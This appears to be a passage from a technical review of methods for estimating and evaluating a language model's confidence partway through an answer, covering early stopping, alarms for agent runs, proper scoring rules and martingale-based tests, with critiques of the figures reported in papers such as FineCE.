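The threshold was 10⁻¹⁰. Entropy stays below that value only if all the tokens other than the most probable one have a combined probability of less than about four in a trillion. In the Marie Curie biography example, the entropies were around 1. Taken literally, the rule would trigger at almost every token, and the first check would come right at the start of the answer, but the reported position on GSM8K is about 13 tokens in. Either the printed threshold is wrong or the rule has a further condition that the paper doesn't mention. In both cases, the results don't show how well a selective entropy rule would work.

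#### Whether 30% of the text is enough

Han and colleagues conclude that FineCE needs only about 30% of the tokens for a reliable estimate. That figure comes from where the first paragraph of a GSM8K answer ended on average (30.4%), and they didn't vary the position to find out how much text the scorer needs.

The FineCE paper also states that GSM8K requires a smaller share of the answer before the confidence check than CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, where it cites up to 34%, and infers that FineCE adapts to the complexity of the task. However, this compares checks at paragraph ends on GSM8K with checks at fixed intervals on the other two. When all three are checked at paragraph ends, GSM8K requires the largest share. With fixed intervals, the check always comes after 30 tokens, so the share is larger only when the answers are shorter.

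The paper's main results suggest that the scorer may be this well calibrated without seeing any of the answer. For the question alone, Llama2-13B had an ECE of 8.9 on GSM8K, 16.2 on CommonsenseQA and 15.5 on TriviaQA. Each is lower than the ECE at the first check under all three rules.

However, the two sets of results are inconsistent. Apart from the unexplained 8.5-point gap in first-paragraph ECE on CommonsenseQA, the paragraph-end values here are 0.5 to 3.2 points higher than in the main results. Several differences between the rules are no larger than that, so the evidence for choosing paragraph ends is weak, although the choice is sensible.

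It is also hard to apply to models that reason at length before answering. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), these models' reasoning lacks clean boundaries between steps. SpanUQ learns where spans begin and end, but only once the response is complete.

### A moving window over the text

If a score takes little enough compute, a system can calculate it at every token, and the designer chooses how much recent text to average instead of where to check. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DeepConf, for cases where a model writes hundreds of solutions to the same problem and the most frequent answer is chosen. DeepConf stops the unpromising solutions early.

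Its token confidence is the negative average log-probability of the k most probable tokens, with k = 20:

Cᵢ = −(1/k) Σⱼ log Pᵢ(j)

This value rises when the model is more certain, because the other tokens in the list then have very low probabilities. With three tokens in the list instead of 20, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. The value isn't a probability, so it is meaningful only when compared with other values. The confidence at a position is the mean of these values over the last 2,048 tokens.

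For each problem, the method runs as follows:

1. The model writes 16 complete solutions, and the method records the lowest window confidence in each.
2. It sets a threshold from these 16 values. The cautious version would keep the best 90% of the solutions and the aggressive version only the best 10%.
3. The model writes further solutions and abandons each one as soon as its window confidence falls below the threshold.
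4. The completed solutions vote, weighted by their confidence. Sampling ends when one answer has a large enough share of the vote or the budget runs out.

On AIME 2025, with a budget of 512 solutions, the aggressive version cut token use by 53% to 85%, depending on the model, and the cautious one by 34% to 56%. Fu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed the same or improved. Their best-known accuracy figure, 99.9% for GPT-OSS-120B, comes from a different experiment, which saved no tokens because the model finished all 512 solutions and DeepConf only chose which ones could vote.

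The preprint, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives more detail on such voting. The table shows accuracy in percent when the confidence score is the mean over the last 2,048 tokens of each solution:

| Model and competition | Plain majority | Best 90% vote | Best 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 87.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
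| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 97.8 | 99.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 88.9 |

Keeping only the most confident solutions can help a lot, but it can also remove correct ones and leave a confident wrong answer in the majority. Each competition has only 30 problems, so a difference of three percentage points is about one problem.

Mean confidence over a window of 2,048 tokens reflects long stretches of low confidence but barely changes with a single mistake. If token confidence drops by 10 for 20 tokens, the window's mean falls by only 0.1. Shorter texts need shorter windows, and *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) used 64 tokens when it applied DeepConf's scores to GSM8K.

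### Checking only where it could change the decision

An easily computed score can also determine where a more demanding check is worthwhile. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes a policy with three outcomes: accept the response, reject it, or run a stronger check. If the initial score is 0.97 or 0.03, the stronger check will seldom change the decision, so it should be used mostly for scores in between.

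*ConfSpec* (2026) applies this idea to single steps of reasoning. A small model drafts a step and judges whether it is acceptable. If the small model gives its judgment a high enough probability, the judgment stands. Otherwise a large model checks the step. The method depends on the small model being right when it is confident, and *ConfSpec* reports that it usually was.

*LocalAgent* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model whether to call a verification tool. Most of the reward is for a correct final answer, and a smaller part is for calling the tool when it is needed and not otherwise. Without a limit on this smaller part, the model could have earned rewards for using the tool well while giving wrong answers. *SVR* (2026) trains a model to judge each complete attempt, and accepts an attempt only if the model judges it correct with confidence above a threshold. Neither method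 learns where in a text to check, because *LocalAgent* decides once per item and *SVR* checks after every attempt.

### False alarms from repeated checks

More checks catch errors sooner, but they also give a sound answer more chances to fail. Suppose each check has a 2% chance of stopping an answer that would have ended correctly. If the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 does so is

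1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33

With 400 checks, almost no sound answer would reach its end without a false alarm. Real checks aren't independent, because neighbouring scores come from nearly the same text. With 20 checks, the chance of a false alarm on a sound answer could be anywhere from 2%, if all the checks always agreed, to 40%, if no two alarms ever fell on the same answer. The false-alarm rate of a single check is therefore a poor guide to the rate for the whole procedure.

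One remedy is to divide the permitted rate among the checks. If the total is 5% and there are 20 checks, each gets 0.25%. This keeps the total within 5% however the checks depend on one another, but it is often too strict, and the number of checks has to be known in advance. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) avoids fixing the number by giving the j-th segment of a text an error rate of 6δ/(π²j²), where δ is the total. For a total of 5%, the first three segments get 3.0%, 0.8% and 0.3%, and the sum never exceeds 5% however many segments follow.

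#### What perfect scores would guarantee

True success probabilities wouldn't need such a correction. Suppose 60% of answers would end correctly if left to finish, and the system stops an answer as soon as its success probability falls to 0.3 or below. At most 30% of the stopped answers would have been correct. Even if all the other answers end correctly, the system can stop at most 57% of answers, because the overall success rate is 60%. It therefore stops at most 0.57 × 0.3 = 0.17 of all answers by mistake, or 29% of the correct ones. This limit holds for any number of checks, and it falls to 7% with a threshold of 0.1.

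A real scorer's errors break this guarantee, because each check adds an error that can push the score below the threshold. Good calibration at every position doesn't prevent this. With perfect scores, a threshold of 0.3 ensures that at most 30% of the stopped answers would have been right, but it doesn't set the same limit on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of right answers that the system stops.

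#### A test for the whole sequence

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, control the share of successful runs that an alarm ever interrupts. They work with agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several actions, and a verifier scores the run after each action. Their method needs a set of finished runs with known outcomes, which it splits in two:

1. On one part, it fits a classifier for each step t that estimates the success probability gₜ from all scores so far.
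2. It converts this estimate to a ratio, where π is the overall share of successful runs:

   Mₜ = (1 − gₜ)/gₜ × π/(1 − π)

3. On the other part, it takes only the successful runs and records the highest value that Mₜ reaches in each.
4. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that few of these maxima exceed it, with a margin for the limited number of runs.

Mₜ estimates how many times more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. If π is 0.6 and gₜ has fallen to 0.2, Mₜ is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. If the probabilities are exact, Ville's inequality guarantees that Mₜ ever reaches 1/α in at most a share α of successful runs. For α = 0.1, the alarm would sound at Mₜ = 10, which with π = 0.6 means the success probability has fallen to about 0.13.

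Since the probabilities are only estimates, the guarantee comes from the third and fourth steps. These steps also work with any other score, because they measure the effect of repeated checking on complete runs. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% certainty requires at least 59 successful runs for setting the threshold. The guarantee covers new runs only if they resemble the calibration runs.

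In tests with three agents and six datasets, the method controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than thresholds on the verifier's scores. On one dataset, it kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. Skipping a random fifth of the tasks would save as many tokens and keep 80% of the accuracy, so the gain is moderate.

DeepConf's threshold also accounts for repeated checks, since it comes from the lowest value in each complete solution. But because the 16 solutions include wrong ones, the threshold controls how many solutions the method stops overall, not how many correct ones it stops. The threshold is also imprecise because it is based on only 16 values. If it is the second-lowest of the 16, the method stops 12% of new solutions on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points.

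Strict control leaves many failures undetected. *CURA* (2026) tested alarms for agents that operate a computer, and repeated the split into calibration and test runs 200 times:

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Actual rate | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 24% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 41% |
| 20% | 14.0% | 56% |

A variant based on Ville's inequality had a false-alarm rate of 9.7% at a limit of 10%, but caught fewer failures.

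#### Stopping because the answer is ready

A system can also stop a model's reasoning when confidence is high and more text would add little. It then needs to limit how often it stops too early with a wrong answer. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) uses an upper threshold to stop on problems the model has probably solved and a lower one to stop on problems it is unlikely to solve within its budget. The user sets the permitted error rate.

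*Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) chooses its threshold by testing the complete stopping procedure on held-out problems. It starts with a very cautious threshold and moves to less cautious ones as long as a statistical test shows the error rate is below the limit. This works with poorly calibrated scores too, but *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the procedure then tends to select cautious thresholds and saves less computation. Coarse scores, such as confidence a model states in words, also leave few thresholds to choose from, and FineCE's written scores could have the same problem.

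*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) guarantees a limit on how often its method mistakes random movement of its signal for a trend, but not on how often the early answer is wrong.

### Filtering answers

The simplest use of a score is to keep the answers above a threshold and discard the rest. Han and colleagues report that keeping only Llama2-13B's answers with a confidence above 0.8 improved accuracy on GSM8K by 39.5%. They don't report what share of the answers passed the filter, which makes the result hard to judge, because a filter could reach 100% accuracy by keeping a single correct answer.

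The accuracy before filtering gives a rough upper bound on the share of answers the filter kept. The model solved 31.0% of the problems before FineCE's training. If the 39.5% improvement is in percentage points, 70.5% of the kept answers were correct. Since only 31 in 100 answers were correct, the filter can have kept at most 44 in 100. If it kept just 20, about 14 of these were correct, and it discarded the other 17 correct answers. If the improvement is relative, accuracy rose only to 43.2%, and the filter could have kept up to 72 in 100.

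On either reading, the kept answers were correct less often than their scores implied. If scores above 0.8 were calibrated, at least 80% of these answers would have been correct. The conclusion is the same using the model's accuracy after training, 33.6%. By contrast, SpanUQ reports both the error rate and the share of spans removed in its test against human judgment.

### Reflecting instead of stopping

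A solution with low confidence may need only a small correction. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the same window confidence as DeepConf, but when the value is low, the system pauses the solution and prompts the model with the problem, the text so far and a request to find and correct errors. It then adds the correction to the solution, and the model continues from there.

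In one example, the model kept reconsidering whether a grid in a counting problem could have empty rows. On reflection, it concluded that it had misread a condition, and it went on to count the possible colourings.

The table compares the methods for Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, with 32 solutions per problem. "Restart" deletes the last sentence and lets the model continue without a review.

| Method | Accuracy | Interrupted solutions that ended correctly | Tokens (millions) |
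|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.0% | – | 16.7 |
| DeepConf | 73.3% | – | 15.6 |
| Restart | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 |
| Reflection | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 |

Reflection solved 25 of the 30 problems, three more than DeepConf, using 15% more tokens. With so few problems, chance could account for the difference. The vote counts also give reason to doubt that reflection caused the whole gain. For each problem, the method generated 16 solutions to set the threshold at the 10th percentile, then monitored another 16, of which about two should have fallen below the threshold. Changing two votes out of 32 would alter the winning answer only if the vote was already close.

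The share of interrupted solutions that ended correctly is better evidence. It was nearly twice as high with reflection as with a restart, which shows that a review helps more than another attempt at the same place. But some of these solutions would have ended correctly without any intervention, so not all of the 65.8% were rescued.

The comparison also doesn't show that low confidence is the right trigger, because no test placed reviews at random positions. In a smaller test with two solutions per problem, the threshold came from a single solution, so another solution would fall below it about half the time, regardless of quality. Reflection still reached 80.0%, compared with 70.0% for DeepConf, so reviews may help almost wherever they occur.

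A trigger based on low confidence also misses wrong solutions that the model is confident in. *A Single Revision Step Improves Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a review after DeepConf has finished. For each completed solution, the model receives a summary of the leading answers, with the support and one argument for each, and may then revise its conclusion. With GPT-OSS on HMMT 2025, this solved 28 of 30 problems, compared with 25 for DeepConf alone. The summary provides information from other solutions that a review of a single text lacks, but if several solutions share an error, it could also lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

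(Both papers print the confidence formula inconsistently. Zeng and colleagues omit the minus sign but still treat higher values as more confident, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues keep it but treat higher values as less certain. Followed literally, both would intervene where the model is most certain. Their programs presumably use the right sign, but anyone who reimplements the methods should check.)

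### Sampling until an answer is confident enough

*GrACE*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, uses confidence to decide when to stop sampling complete answers. The model writes one answer at a time and returns the first with a confidence of at least 0.8. If none of eight answers reaches 0.8, the method chooses among them by a vote weighted by confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of answers in brackets. "Stop on agreement" ends sampling once the same answer has come up often enough.

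| Model and questions | Majority of eight | Stop on agreement | *GrACE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MathQA | 79.6 (8) | 79.1 (4.35) | 80.5 (4.48) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Challenge | 86.3 (8) | 85.9 (2.34) | 87.2 (2.14) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MathQA | 85.0 (8) | 84.1 (3.79) | 87.7 (3.87) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 89.5 (8) | 88.7 (2.23) | 90.1 (2.47) |

*GrACE* needed at most about half as many answers as the majority vote, and stopping on agreement saved about as many. *GrACE* was 1.3 to 3.6 points more accurate than stopping on agreement, but it required training on 2,000 questions from each dataset, while the voting methods need no training. With Llama-3.1-8B, the confidence score for the first answer was high enough to stop there on 80.1% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 38.6% of the harder MathQA questions.

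The same threshold works badly with poorly calibrated scores. On MathQA, when Llama-3.1-8B stated its confidence in words, it was so overconfident that it stopped after 1.3 answers on average, and accuracy fell to 73.3%. P(True) scores were too low, so the model wrote 6.8 answers on average and reached 77.7%. Weighting the votes of all eight answers by the confidence stated in words gave 81.1%, so those scores ranked answers well enough for a vote even though they were too high for a fixed threshold.

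Repeated checks are a problem here too, but the error is a false acceptance. Suppose a model can't solve a question and 5% of its wrong answers get a confidence above 0.8, the threshold for acceptance. Over eight independent attempts, the chance that the system accepts a wrong answer is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. This doesn't lower accuracy if the system would otherwise have taken a vote among wrong answers, but it matters if the system could have passed the question to a person. The threshold should therefore be based on tests of the whole sampling procedure, not on the calibration of single answers.

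## Testing whether a sequence of scores is right

Most studies judge confidence scores by ECE and AUROC, but scores can be perfect on both measures and still never trigger a rule such as stopping an answer when its confidence falls below 0.3.

### What ECE and AUROC miss

Suppose half of all prefixes have a success probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. The table compares four scorers on these prefixes, using five equal bins for the ECE.

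| Scores for the two kinds of prefix | ECE | AUROC | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (the truth) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 and 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

The constant score 0.5 has an ECE of zero, and only the Brier score and AUROC show the problem that it is the same for both kinds of prefix. Raghu and colleagues point out that replacing the true probabilities in any bin with their average keeps the ECE at zero but removes every difference within the bin.

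AUROC detects the constant scorer but gives the other three the same value, because their scores differ only by strictly increasing distortions, which squeeze the scores together or push them all towards 1 without changing their order.

The third scorer passes both tests because it ranks the prefixes as well as the truth does, and its two scores fall into the same bin, where their errors cancel. With ten bins, the scores would fall into separate bins and the ECE would rise to 0.35.

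### A proper score for every prefix

A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true probability, and no other value, gives the best expected result. The Brier score has this property. If the success probability is q and the scorer reports F, the expected squared error is

q(1 − F)² + (1 − q)F² = q(1 − q) + (F − q)²

No scorer can avoid the first term, and the second is zero only if F equals q. The log score is log F after a success and log(1 − F) after a failure, so higher values are better. It is also strictly proper.

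The Trajectory Proper Score (TPS), which Raghu and colleagues proposed in May 2026, applies such a rule at every position of a run and adds up the results:

TPS = Σₜ wₜ S(Fₜ, Y)

Here Fₜ is the confidence at position t, Y is the final outcome, S is a strictly proper score for which higher is better, and the weights wₜ are positive and fixed in advance. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even though all positions share one outcome and neighbouring scores are closely related. At each position, any departure from the true success probability lowers the expected score, so only the sequence that is right at every position maximizes the expected total.

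The experiments put more weight on early positions, since an early misjudgment can affect everything that follows. For a run of T steps, the weights are

wₜ = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1))

which gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for four steps. But these weights depend on the length of the run, and nobody knows the length at the start. Suppose half of all runs succeed, always after two steps, and the others fail after eight. The first step then has a weight of 0.67 in successful runs and 0.22 in failed ones. The best report at the first step becomes 0.75, although the true probability is 0.5. Raghu and colleagues note that with such weights their theorem applies within each length. Giving step t the same weight in every run would avoid the problem.

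#### Results on agent benchmarks

The experiments used one model, Gemma 4 31B, as an agent on four benchmarks: StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several unstated steps), HotpotQA (questions that combine facts from different documents), Tau2-Bench (conversations in which the agent also uses tools) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). At every step, the model stated its confidence that it would succeed at the task.

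The table covers the completed runs on three benchmarks and uses the log score. "Rescaled" scores have been through Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to known outcomes, in this case always those of the other half of the runs. The constant is the benchmark's success rate. AUROC is calculated from a weighted average of each run's scores.

| Benchmark | Success rate | AUROC, stated | AUROC, rescaled | TPS, stated | TPS, rescaled | TPS, constant |
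|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.842 | 0.701 | 0.709 | −0.569 | −0.425 | −0.436 |
| HotpotQA | 0.583 | 0.556 | 0.544 | −2.642 | −0.677 | −0.679 |
| Tau2-Bench | 0.443 | 0.623 | 0.611 | −6.351 | −0.679 | −0.687 |

On all three, the stated confidence did worse than the constant. On Tau2-Bench, the model mostly stated 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00, which rescaling turned into 0.33, 0.34 and 0.47. This hardly changed the AUROC but removed almost the whole penalty. The rescaled scores were still barely better than the constant, so they contained little information about which runs would succeed.

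The figure of −6.351 depends partly on how a confidence of 1 is handled. The log score gives an infinite penalty for a confidence of 1 in a failed run, so 1 was replaced with 0.999999, which gives a penalty of 13.8. Under the Brier score, the result on Tau2-Bench changed from −0.543 to −0.243, and the constant scored −0.247. The conclusion is the same, but the difference looks much smaller.

### Runs without an outcome

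Only 163 of 500 WebShop runs reached an outcome usable for computing ECE, AUROC or the basic TPS. Another 145 hit the 30-step limit, and 192 ended because the agent produced output the software couldn't read.

Leaving out the runs that hit the limit makes the test easier. Those runs were on average three times as long as the completed ones, which suggests their tasks were harder, yet the agent's mean confidence differed by only 0.007 between the two groups.

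Raghu and colleagues handle such a run by estimating its success probability at the point where it stopped, q_Z. They then score each earlier position as a mixture of both outcomes:

q_Z S(Fₜ, 1) + (1 − q_Z) S(Fₜ, 0)

A simpler version sets q_Z to 0, which treats every unfinished run as a failure. On WebShop, adding the 145 unfinished runs in this way raised the TPS of the rescaled confidence from −0.816 to −0.657. The TPS rose because most of the scores were low, and low scores do well when the calculation assumes failure, not because the confidence itself had improved.

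To test that assumption, the researchers resumed HotpotQA runs that had hit their limit of seven steps. They sampled up to ten continuations from each and got enough usable results for 87 runs. On average, 24% of the continuations succeeded. None succeeded in about two thirds of the runs, but more than half succeeded in 23% of the runs. Replacing the assumed failures with these success rates lowered the TPS from −0.469 to −0.574, so the assumption had made the scores look better than they were.

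No estimate of q_Z is needed if the step limit used in testing also applies in practice. Running out of steps is then a failure, and the score should predict success within the limit. Estimating q_Z makes sense if the limit exists only to save money during testing.

#### Stopping runs that look bad

The method makes two assumptions. First, for a given task, the limit is unrelated to when the run would have reached its outcome. Second, given the text so far, knowing that the run was stopped doesn't help predict whether it would have succeeded. A fixed step limit plausibly meets both conditions, but a monitor that stops runs because they look bad violates the first.

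Stopping runs early can make a correct score look wrong. Suppose a prefix has a success probability of 0.5, and after the next step the probability is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. A monitor stops the run if it is 0.2. Of the completed runs, 80% succeed, so the correct score of 0.5 looks far too low. Counting the stopped runs as failures lowers the success rate to 40%, which makes the score look too high. The true rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, but the 0.2 can't be measured from the stopped runs because they never finished.

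This problem affects anyone who evaluates a scorer on data from a system that already uses it to stop answers. One remedy is to let a random fifth of the flagged answers finish and count each one five times. Sampling continuations from the stopped text can also work if the decision to stop depended only on that text.

Raghu and colleagues exclude the 192 runs with unreadable output because such output is also evidence of trouble. The exclusion is consistent with their assumptions, but it removes 38% of the runs, which a user would probably count as failures.

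### Looking for drift

True success probabilities form a martingale, so their average over many answers stays the same from one position to the next. We can therefore test the scores without labels by checking whether mean confidence changes between an early and a late position in the same complete answers.

Suppose the mean confidence in 400 answers is 0.62 after 100 tokens and 0.70 after 500, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the mean change is 0.3/√400 = 0.015, so a rise of 0.08 is very unlikely to be chance. Accuracy is the same at both positions because the answers are the same. Since the expected calibration error (ECE) is never smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, the ECEs at the two positions must add up to at least 0.08.

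The averages at both positions have to cover the same answers. If short answers drop out, the later average covers only longer answers, perhaps to harder problems. An answer that ends before token 500 should therefore keep its final score. The choice of positions also can't depend on later text. Han and colleagues score answers just before the last paragraph, which can't be identified until the answer ends, so even true success probabilities could drift between the first paragraph and that point.

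The FineCE paper doesn't give the mean confidence at each position. For Llama2-13B on GSM8K, the reported ECEs of 9.3 and 8.4 would allow that mean to drift by up to 17.7 percentage points.

A useless scorer can pass this test by always giving the same score, which never drifts. Errors can also cancel, for example if high scores tend to fall and low scores tend to rise by the same amount.

### Belief movement

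In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) derive a test that can detect such opposite errors. They define the movement of a sequence of probabilities as the sum of its squared changes, and the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p). If the probabilities form a martingale, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

In their example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability of two heads. The probability starts at 0.25, which is an uncertainty of 0.1875. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to 1 or 0, for a movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0 and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

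For a single step from p to p′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

This is positive if a score above 0.5 falls or one below 0.5 rises. Too much movement on average therefore means that scores tend to return towards 0.5, as they would if each new sentence changed the score too much and the change was later reversed. Too little movement means that scores tend to move further towards 0 or 1 than they should.

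A single answer can be enough to detect extreme cases. If the first score is 0.5, the total movement of true probabilities exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. A score that alternates between 0.5 and 0.9 passes that limit after 17 moves. For a collection of answers, one can test whether the average difference is zero, but Augenblick and Rabin advise using this test only if the total movement is at least 3.

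However, a step from exactly 0.5 always contributes zero, so a scorer that goes from 0.5 to 0.75 in every answer would pass this test. The drift test would reject that scorer, so it makes sense to use both.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand people who forecast geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. An algorithm's predictions of baseball games moved slightly too little, and prices on a betting market moved by close to the justified amount once the researchers had removed very rapid changes.

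#### Noise that looks like overreaction

Random error in the scores adds movement. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², the errors add an average of 2σ² to the movement at each step. This is a serious problem for success probabilities estimated from a few continuations. With 16 continuations and a true value of 0.5, σ² is 0.0156, so eight steps add 0.25, as much as the largest possible uncertainty. Such estimates would fail the test even though the quantity they estimate is a martingale.

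Whether to correct for the noise depends on its source. The test should correct for sampling error in a measurement, but errors in a trained scorer's output should count against the scorer because they are part of what the user gets.

Two studies have applied tests like these to language models. *Martingale Score* (2025) regresses the change in a belief on the belief before the change and measures the slope. The slope is zero for a martingale. A positive slope means that beliefs predictably become more extreme, which the paper calls entrenchment.

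Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) used both the slope and belief movement in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Five models chose chemical and biological experiments in several rounds. Another language model read their reasoning and estimated how likely they thought each option was to be part of the best candidate. The beliefs moved too much and the slope was negative, most clearly after the first results, which means the models were overreacting to new data.

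Measurement error alone can produce a negative slope, because a belief measured too high will usually seem to fall afterwards. For example, if true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the measurement error has one of 0.1, a rational model would have a slope of −0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = −0.2. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found overreaction. Measurement error can't explain the entrenchment that the earlier method found in forecasting and paper reviews, because it pushes the slope in the other direction. Neither study tests a model's confidence that its own answer will be correct.

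### The AIME results in FineCE's tables

Han and colleagues include the 30 problems of AIME 2024 among their six datasets. Some baseline AUROCs on it are strangely low, far below the 50 expected by chance. Verb, in which the model states its confidence along with its answer, scored 6.1 with Llama3.1-8B, 11.3 with Qwen2.5-7B and 14.9 with Llama2-13B. Multi-Step, which asks for a confidence at each step, scored between 11.6 and 30.3. On the other five datasets, Verb scored between 53.7 and 72.9.

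An AUROC of 6.1 would mean that wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than right ones. Reversing the scores would give 93.9, far better than FineCE's 70.4 with the same model. So the low value isn't evidence that stated confidence is uninformative, and it is a poor baseline for showing that FineCE is better.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. Llama3.1-8B solved four of the 30 problems before any training, and with so few correct answers, random scores would give AUROC values with a standard deviation of about 16 points. The value of 6.1 is almost three standard deviations below 50, and all twelve values for the two methods are below 50. Two other baselines, one based on token probabilities and one on semantic entropy, scored between 57 and 74 on the same problems, so any mistake, such as reversed labels, must have affected only the stated confidences. Alternatively, the models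 may have been more confident when they were wrong.

Other values make it unclear which answers the AUROC was computed from. The appendix gives an accuracy of 0.0% on AIME for Llama2-13B with two of the baselines, P(IK) and SuC, but the main results list AUROC values of 72.1 and 57.3 for them. AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones, so it is undefined if no answer is correct. The values for Verb don't fit one answer per problem either. Four correct and 26 incorrect answers form 104 pairs, so the possible AUROC values closest to the reported 6.1 are 5.8 and 6.25. Han and colleagues may have used several answers per problem or averaged several runs, but they don't say so.

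FineCE's own results on AIME are no more informative. After training, Llama2-13B solved 3.3% of the problems, or one in 30. If it answered each problem once, FineCE's AUROC of 75.3 would show only that the one correct answer ranked above about 22 of the 29 incorrect ones. It is better to judge FineCE on the other five datasets alone.

### Averages over positions

FineCE's average AUROC is higher than its AUROC at both reported single positions in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, not just for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. Its average ECE is lower than at both positions in 17 of them. These gaps are unexplained, but Han and colleagues may have averaged each answer's scores before computing the measures, which would reduce random error. If so, the results describe an average that is available only once the answer is finished, not the confidence of any prefix.

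Raghu and colleagues show that evaluating such an average can also penalize correct scores. Suppose the success probability starts at 0.5 and then becomes 0.7 or 0.3. The correct scores average 0.6 or 0.4, which is 0.1 away from the best final estimate of 0.7 or 0.3. A scorer that wrongly reports 0.9 or 0.1 at the second position averages exactly 0.7 or 0.3, so it gets a better Brier score. If the lowest score is used instead of the average, a scorer that always starts with 1 does better than one that correctly starts with 0.5, because the 1 is never the lowest score.

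Average scores can still help rank finished runs. On Tau2-Bench, the average stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.536 for the last score. On StrategyQA, the last score had the higher AUROC, 0.752 compared with 0.717 for the average. Neither result shows whether the intermediate scores were right.

### The choice of label

A proper scoring rule rewards confidence scores that match the probability of whatever event the labels record, and no measure can correct for the choice of labels. A harmless false step should get a high confidence score under FineCE's labels, and a falsehood that the model always repeats should get one under SpanUQ's. Both should get a low score if the labels are human judgments.

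Errors in the labels also change which scores appear correct. A human annotator disagreed with Obeso and colleagues' labels 16% of the time. If that share of labels were wrong at random, the score that best matched the labels for a certainly true statement would be 0.84, and a scorer that correctly gave it 1 would look overconfident.

### What a sound evaluation would report

- The event that the score predicts, the source of the labels, and how often people agree with them on a sample.
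- The model that continues the text, its sampling settings and any limit on length.
- The rule that sets the check positions, and the number of answers still running at each.
- A proper score at every position, next to that of a constant equal to the success rate. ECE and AUROC can then show whether the problem lies in the scale or the ranking.
- The weights of the positions, if the evaluation combines them, and whether they depend on the length of the answer.
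- Results before and after any rescaling, and the data used to fit it.
- The number of correct and incorrect answers behind each AUROC, with error bars from resampling whole questions, because scores from the same answer aren't independent.
- The number of runs without an outcome, the reason each one stopped, and how the evaluation treated them.
- The mean change in confidence between fixed early and late positions, and the movement compared with the reduction in uncertainty.
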